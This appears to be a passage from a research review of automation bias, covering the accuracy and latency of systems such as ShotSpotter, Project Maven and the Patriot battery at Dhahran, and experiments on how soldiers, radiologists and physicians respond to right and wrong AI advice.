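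A rough hit rate is easier to estimate, because the count of missed shootings also includes only confirmed ones. If 13% of Manhattan's 102 alerts in January 2022 were confirmed shootings, the system reported about 13 and missed 20, a hit rate of about 40%. The 13% comes from the whole city in another month, so the actual hit rate could be quite different.

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that police judged 25% of ShotSpotter alerts unfounded, compared with 24% of 911 calls about gunfire. The auditors classed 63% of alerts and 61% of calls as "productive", but this category includes cases that officers closed with "no report needed", the most common outcome for both. These figures suggest that ShotSpotter is about as reliable as 911 callers who report gunfire, but they don't show how reliable either is.

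### What is known about Maven's accuracy

According to the most quoted figures for Maven, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The figures come from a Bloomberg feature by Manson, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised on 29 February 2024. The models behind the 60% figure are therefore at least nearly three years old.

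Manson later reported that Maven's detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The scores rose again after the contractors retrained the models on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but Manson did not say by how much.

Two accuracy figures from Maven's first months in use come from different places and may also measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections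 are wrong. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the NGA began a pilot program that year to set a common standard for testing such models.

There appears to be no newer public comparison between Maven and human analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes dramatic improvement since 2024, but it is referring to the whole platform and gives no detection rate. Manson said in 2026 that models trained to recognise Chinese ships were still less accurate than anyone wanted, despite an enormous amount of data. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she added that target recognition on board drones had not been successful. The 60% figure is therefore evidence about Maven in early 2024, not about how today's models compare with analysts.

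Identifying objects in satellite images is hard even for good models. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told The Cipher Brief in *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that a face fills about 80% of the picture at an airport passport gate, while an object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02% of a satellite image.

### Where the time goes

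A correct signal can still arrive too late. Delay has five parts, shown separately in this invented example. Some trucks park at a depot at 02:00.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A drone next passes over the depot and films the trucks | 02:12 |
| Transmission | The video reaches headquarters | 02:15 |
| Processing | Detection software labels the trucks | 02:20 |
| Summarising | A language model includes them in its half-hourly briefing | 02:30 |
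| Reading | The officer reaches that line | 02:45 |

The latency is 45 minutes. If the software took one minute instead of five, the officer would still not get the detections until the 02:30 briefing. Whitworth said that the NGA had improved its latency by 80% in a year, referring to the speed at which its models process images. Commanders benefit from this only if slow processing was delaying their reports. Processing can also slow down again as use grows. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’*, Whitworth warned that the NGA was running many more models, which produced many more detections, on the same computing power as in 2017.

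Faster processing can make a large difference when the other steps are fast too. Breaking Defense reported Whitworth as saying that, in one exercise, a targeting cell that used Maven cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. That figure does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

In hospitals, sensing can be the slowest step. The Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes, but a patient's score may depend on a blood test nobody has taken yet. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

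ShotSpotter's reviewers aim to finish checking a possible gunshot within 60 seconds. In June 2023, New York officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. That difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is much smaller than the five minutes claimed in public data. The police start timing when they receive the alert, so the difference would be smaller still if ShotSpotter's response time were measured from the shot. But callers also take time to dial 911, and nobody records how long.

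### True reports in the wrong order

Every report has an event time, when something happened, and a report time, when the report arrived. Suppose a convoy drives north over a bridge at 02:00 and passes a crossroads ten kilometres further north at 02:20. A camera at the crossroads reports it immediately, but the drone at the bridge has lost its radio link, so its report arrives at 02:40. If the software sorts by report time, the convoy seems to have reached the crossroads before the bridge, and a language model could then write that it has turned back south. An officer who checked the video might not notice the error, because it would show trucks in both places.

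A database that stores both times can put the reports in the right order once it has them, but until 02:40 nothing in it shows that a report is missing. Designers can make the system wait for late reports, which delays every briefing. Or they can make it publish at once and correct the briefing later, but by then an officer may already have sent troops to the southern road.

The gap between the two times can also last for years. In 2026 an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, that had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A satellite image from 2012 would correctly show the building as part of the compound. If a briefing gave the date someone retrieved the image instead of the date the satellite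 took it, the reader could not tell that it was out of date.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air defence battery assigned to protect the area never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a timing error.

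When a Patriot's radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be a moment later and looks for it only in a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the system was switched on, and the computer converted this count into seconds using numbers only 24 binary digits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut it short. The error was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which added up to 0.0034 seconds after an hour (36,000 ticks) and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours (3.6 million ticks). GAO's figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so a missile would travel 687 metres in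 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system would lose its target once the range gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar was working, but the computer had calculated the wrong place to search for the Scud.

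The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. American commanders did not attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received the Israeli data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this data, but they did not. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems that long.

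They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use. Such a test measures the device but cannot show whether a crew expecting a missile attack would switch off its radar, even for 90 seconds, because of a warning that gave no number of hours.

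## Experiments in which people receive right and wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) set the pattern for experiments on how people use advice that is sometimes wrong. Participants flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants were 80 student volunteers, and that those with the computer had a far lower response rate than those with only the flight instruments.

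According to *Automation*, a NASA report on the same kind of experiment, the computer aid modestly improved performance on events that it handled correctly but led to omission errors. People without the aid faced exactly the same events, so these errors came from having the aid and not from general carelessness.

The overall benefit of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose that people without the aid catch 90% of problems, and that people with it catch 95% of the problems it flags but only 60% of those it misses. People then catch fewer problems with the aid than without it if it misses more than one problem in seven. Experimenters plant many failures to have enough cases to study, which can make a useful aid look harmful.

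Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked an aid.

### Identifying aircraft

In a much larger experiment, conducted in 2022 and published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

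Participants had to recognise each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Under both descriptions, the advice was right or wrong at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

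Kahn and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
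| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, so they are the relevant figures for a commander who wants to know how often a wrong report will mislead someone. Halving the number of trials gives almost the same result, with 20 out of about 258 for the cadets (7.8%) and 143 out of about 796 for the civilians (18.0%).

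The figures for right advice cannot show whether either group under-relied on the AI, because there is no count of the trials in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Kahn and colleagues treat the figures as rejections and conclude that people discount right advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But the civilians' figure, 718, is about 90% of the roughly 796 trials in which they received right advice, so it seems to include every trial in which they did not switch, even when their first answer already matched the advice.

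Military training may not explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. In the practice rounds, the civilians were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment for it may be incomplete.

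All the civilians took the test in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, so no adjustment could remove the effect of the date. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and many of the cadets had probably seen a chatbot give a fluent wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. They could test this by giving the task to civilians again. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

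Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Nobody compared cadets with and without AI training, and in the statistical model, people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

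Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who has only a supplier's claims about a system's accuracy could be misled in the same way.

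Both groups treated the AI much like the human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while civilians switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be people's ordinary tendency to take advice.

### Approving strikes

Participants in the aircraft test could check the easier cases themselves, but an officer who has to approve a strike on a building often cannot check and must decide how much to trust the source.

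For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, but this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

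Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias in this study, which is some of the little direct evidence on whether soldiers will approve whatever an AI proposes, as legal scholars often assume. Shereshevsky also calls it "a single study with clear limitations". One limitation is that comparing approval rates shows whose advice people prefer, not how often they accept a wrong target. Participants could have approved fewer strikes when the AI recommended them and still have approved too many of its mistakes.

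People can be more averse to an AI's advice at high stakes without distrusting the AI more. Suppose an officer believes that 97% of the targets from human analysts are genuine, and 93% of those from the AI. If few civilians are nearby and the officer requires an 80% probability that a target is genuine, both sources are good enough. If many civilians are nearby and the officer requires 95.2%, as in the earlier air strike example, only the human analysts are good enough, even though the officer's opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

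Caution may also look like aversion to the AI here, because rejecting the AI's proposal means that no strike takes place. An experiment could separate the two by having the AI advise against a strike that the officer was inclined to approve. An officer who distrusts the AI would discount that advice too, while one who is only cautious would welcome it.

Some people may disregard an AI's information entirely. In an experiment published by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The researchers concluded that people do not necessarily take an AI's data into account just because they have seen it.

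### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, the first ten ratings were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

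| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong ratings but did not remove it. The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, which suggests that right ratings helped the inexperienced most. Readers saw an AI rating in both columns, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right ratings with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced readers would have been correct 60% of the time without the AI, about 20 points of their 60-point gap would be help and 40 would be harm.

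The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the later cases, would get ten cases in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the opening cases were good evidence that the system was much more accurate than that. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

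A later experiment did compare readings with and without AI prompts. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye trackers recorded fewer and shorter looks in these cases. These misses are omission errors like those in the flight simulator, and they seem to have happened partly because readers looked less where the AI had marked nothing. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

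Doctors defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, as the aircraft results would suggest.

### Physicians and language models

Unlike a BI-RADS rating, which is a single category, a language model's advice includes a diagnosis and an argument for it. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

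In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given AI recommendations without inserted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained an inserted error, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

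The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead physicians who had taken the course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No one worked without AI either, so it is unclear whether physicians with faulty recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. A successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the errors, and the trial tested whether warnings beside the recommendations helped.

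*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) relied on the mistakes that an AI makes by itself. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

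When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the consultations without AI, the assistant ran without the doctors seeing its output, and their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. The same misleading symptoms had evidently led the doctors and the AI to the same mistake. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to over-reliance on the displayed suggestion, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

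The experiment included only 13 doctors, too few to rule out either a large effect or no effect. The comparison also favoured the assistant, since doctors without it could not look anything up. The research team includes people from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Physicians can also gain very little from a model that does better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the effect of access ran from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, so the physicians missed out on at least half of the model's advantage. The trial did not measure why, but they may have rejected the model's good answers, or asked it poor questions and never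 seen those answers.

These trials fit a pattern in which right advice helps and wrong advice harms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which right AI advice increased the chance of a right decision tenfold, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to below what people achieved without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

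### Summaries read before or after their sources

Most of these experiments tested recommendations about what to conclude. A summary instead describes what the records contain, and its effect may depend on whether people have already read those records. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026, but with Amazon product reviews rather than high-stakes material such as patient charts or intelligence briefings.

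Researchers paid 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read a product description, then either Amazon's AI summary of the customer reviews or a selection of the reviews themselves, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales. For some products, the researchers had reversed the summary so that it could contradict the reviews. For example, they changed a statement that customers "praise" the camera's picture quality to say that customers "raise concerns" about it.

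People's opinions moved towards whichever they read first, the summary or the reviews. Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn an opinion that a summary had created. A summary had less influence when people had already read the reviews. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews overall, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

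This behaviour is mostly sensible, because someone who has read the reviews learns little from a summary of them and has good reason to doubt one that contradicts them. But people did not seem to know how much the summaries affected them. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their opinion more.

A summary has the most influence when it comes first, as summaries normally do, which is less reassuring for a commander or a doctor. Reading the reviews corrected participants' false impressions only because the experiment showed the reviews to everyone, and the reviews were also short. An officer with a summary of 6,000 records will read a few of the records at most, so a false impression from the summary may never be corrected. The experiment also measured influence rather than over-reliance, because there is no right answer to how much someone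 should like a dog leash.

Wang and colleagues also cite Govers and colleagues, who found that AI summaries made polarised social media discussions seem balanced to readers. If the same happens with intelligence reports, an officer could read a fair-sounding summary and not realise that the sources flatly disagree.

There seem to be few experiments in which professionals make a high-stakes decision from a summary with a planted fault. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted notes, which is a different task from choosing a treatment based on a finished summary that nobody has asked them to check for mistakes.

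### Why the results conflict

The radiologists followed wrong advice most of the time, the cadets seldom did, and the Israeli soldiers preferred human sources. These groups may differ in character or training, but differences between the experiments could have produced these results even if the same people had taken part in all of them.

**The share of wrong advice.** Suppose a doctor follows an AI in 60% of disagreements and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The number of each kind of error in 100 disagreements then depends entirely on how often the AI is right:

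| | AI right in 90 | AI right in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rejects right advice | 36 | 12 |
| Doctor follows wrong advice | 6 | 42 |

One experimenter would report that doctors mostly under-rely on AI, and the other that they mostly over-rely on it, although the doctor behaved identically. Calculating separate rates for right and wrong advice avoids this problem. But the share of wrong advice can change behaviour. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The ten right ratings at the start of the mammography experiment probably increased these errors.

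People who are unsure of their own answer gain more from right advice and are more easily misled by wrong advice. This would explain why the inexperienced radiologists lost the most accuracy when the ratings were wrong, and it may explain part of the gap between the civilians and the cadets. A skilled group can therefore look less biased than beginners simply because it finds the task easier.

Whether people answer before they see the advice may matter as much. Participants in the aircraft test answered first, and the screen then reminded them of their answer, so keeping it took no effort. The radiologists saw the AI's rating alongside the image, so agreeing with it was easiest. A person who wants to finish quickly would therefore look stubborn in the aircraft test and gullible in the mammography experiment. The product-review experiment supports the idea that order matters, because it changed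 only the order.

**The ability to check.** Liu and colleagues report that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide. A BI-RADS rating comes with no explanation or marked location on the image, so a radiologist can check it only by redoing the whole reading. Sánchez suggests that the same problem limits the value of language models in diagnosis, because checking a model's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Physicians therefore cannot easily tell when the model is right and they are wrong. This would explain why some followed ChatGPT's planted errors and others gained little from GPT-4, but no trial has tested it directly.

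High stakes may reduce reliance on AI in some jobs and increase it in others, even among people who trust the AI equally, because the cautious choice differs. In a targeting cell, where a strike could kill civilians, the cautious choice is to reject a strike the AI proposes. In a screening clinic, a radiologist who fears missing a cancer may think it cautious to agree when an AI flags a mammogram as suspicious.

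These explanations are compatible, but the experiments differ from one another in several ways, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, researchers would have to give the same group of people the same cases and change one condition at a time. For example, they could show half of a group of radiologists the AI's rating with the image, and show the other half the same rating only after they had committed to their own.

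### What paid scenarios cannot show

Participants in the surveys lost nothing by being wrong. Whatever they answered, the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the test, and the people who judged Amazon products received $2.50. A doctor or officer who may have to explain a death has much stronger reasons to check the advice, but is also much less free to stop and check it. The surveys cannot show which of these two differences matters more at work.

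The experiments are also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, too little time to develop the habits that form over years of uneventful shifts. Because errors occur in as many as half of the cases, participants may also be more alert than staff whose system is usually right. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often staff in a hospital or headquarters follow wrong advice. Comparisons within each experiment, such as the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong ratings better than beginners, are more likely to hold elsewhere.

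The two kinds of evidence can diverge widely, as they do on targeting. *Black Box Warfare* found that soldiers were reluctant to act on an AI's advice. Yet a reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a passage from the same study describing reports from the war in Gaza that many Israeli operators approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approval are probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to its rules of engagement, under which commanders decided how much uncertainty to accept. If commanders order operators to treat a system's output as good enough, the operators' own trust in AI has little effect on the outcome, and an experiment that tests people one at a time will not detect the problem.

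## Time-pressure experiments, simulators and command exercises

Under a deadline, each minute spent checking one report delays a decision or takes time from the next report. People in a hurry should therefore check less, and following an aid more often under pressure is a mistake only when they skip checks that would have caught serious errors.

### A clock on the screen

For *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues paid Americans to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. In each puzzle, the player had to work out the best medicine from the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each patient and turned red at zero, though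 players could still answer after that.

In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes, with or without the clock. They scored 1 point for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that a player's final answer matched.

| | Average score: no clock / clock | Seconds per patient: no clock / clock | Over-reliance: no clock / clock |
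|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after the player's own answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When players saw the advice first, time pressure increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) in the 40% of puzzles where the AI did not recommend the best medicine. Their average score fell by only 0.03, partly because this increase amounted to about seven puzzles in 100, and in some of those the player still earned half a point. Some of the increase may also have been unrelated to the AI, because the measure counts any mistake that happens to match the AI's, and players without AI made many more mistakes under time pressure.

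Players who saw the advice first also earned points faster under time pressure, about 1.1 a minute compared with 0.6 without it, which matters when patients are queuing. But a player who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.70 while spending only a few seconds on each patient, so judging players by points per minute would reward them for not thinking at all. Whether the extra speed is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm a wrong medicine does compared with a longer wait.

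In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 56% with the clock and 51% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players kept up their pace after the clock disappeared, which probably hid part of its effect. If dispatchers do the same, habits from a busy night could carry over into a quiet one, but nobody has tested that with this design.

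Players who over-relied more than most in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half. Under time pressure, the half of the players who over-relied less did better than the AI alone, while the other half did not. An average over-reliance rate for a whole control room could therefore hide a few people who accept nearly everything the AI produces.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per slide

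*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, whereas the alien doctors were beginners at an invented task. The pathology participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images.

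For half of the images in each round, participants saw a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the countdown ended. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a DNA test. Testing a sample with too few tumour cells may produce a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment.

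| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Wrong advice overturned a right answer about 7% of the time, with or without the countdown. These errors were larger under pressure, and Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, concluded that pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe. But the size of the errors varied widely, and a simple test on the published averages gives a probability of about 0.2 that chance alone would produce a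 gap this large. The data would also fit a true difference in error frequency of about four percentage points in either direction. The firmest result is that participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under pressure (p = 0.017).

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some participants would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without AI. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so how many is unknown. But the 560 answers behind the figure also include cases where the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher than 7% among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a right answer.

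The AI reduced the average error, but at the 25% line participants followed it from a right decision to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong decision to a right one only 29 times. A hospital that judged this aid by average error alone would miss that it may not have improved decisions about the DNA test.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. If 40% of the cells are tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 55% and the AI estimates 60%, the AI's error can seem to confirm the expert's. When both had erred in the same direction and their estimates were close, the AI's estimate had more than twice the influence of the expert's first estimate on the final answer (weights of 0.60 and 0.25). When the estimates were far apart, the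 weights were about equal (0.43 and 0.47).

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but it seemed to weaken it. For every ten points between the AI's estimate and the expert's first one, the final answer was 6.5 points further from the AI's estimate without the countdown and 5.6 points further with it. The same change would appear if experts gave all advice slightly more weight when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues ran a second analysis to address this problem for confirmation bias in general, but did not repeat it for the two time conditions. The apparent drop in confirmation bias may therefore just reflect the greater weight that hurried experts gave the AI.

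### Hurry does not always increase reliance

The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools is mixed, though Padmakumar and colleagues describe it as robust. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less.

Hurried people may choose whichever answer takes the least work. That means copying the advice if it is on the screen from the start, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one. This would explain why time pressure raised over-reliance among the alien doctors by 18 points when the advice came first, but by only eight when it came second. The pathologists had also answered before they saw the AI's advice, but they had done so two weeks earlier, so for them the advice effectively came first.

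Relying more on an aid under time pressure can improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. When an aid is unreliable, following it more makes results worse.

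Other researchers did not find this benefit. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage X-rays with as little as 4.5 seconds per image. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the damage from time pressure only when its advice came after the person had inspected the image. A preference for the easiest answer does not obviously explain that result.

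People may also consult an aid more often without deferring to it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning task. As time grew short, participants used the automation more often, but the way they solved the problem did not detectably change. Someone who only counted requests to an AI would see this as growing dependence.

### When a reliable aid fails

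In simulators, researchers can let people get used to a reliable aid and then make it fail. Experiments with countdowns of a few seconds cannot reproduce a long shift during which an aid has worked well.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people supervised a simulated technical system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Some accepted a wrong diagnosis because they had not checked all the relevant readings. Others looked at readings that contradicted the diagnosis but explained them away or did not take them in.

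Experiencing a failure affected people's later behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Control-room staff could therefore become sceptical quickly after one visible mistake, while trust builds slowly. People who had used the most automated aid also had trouble returning to manual work, as Bainbridge's theory of fading skills predicts.

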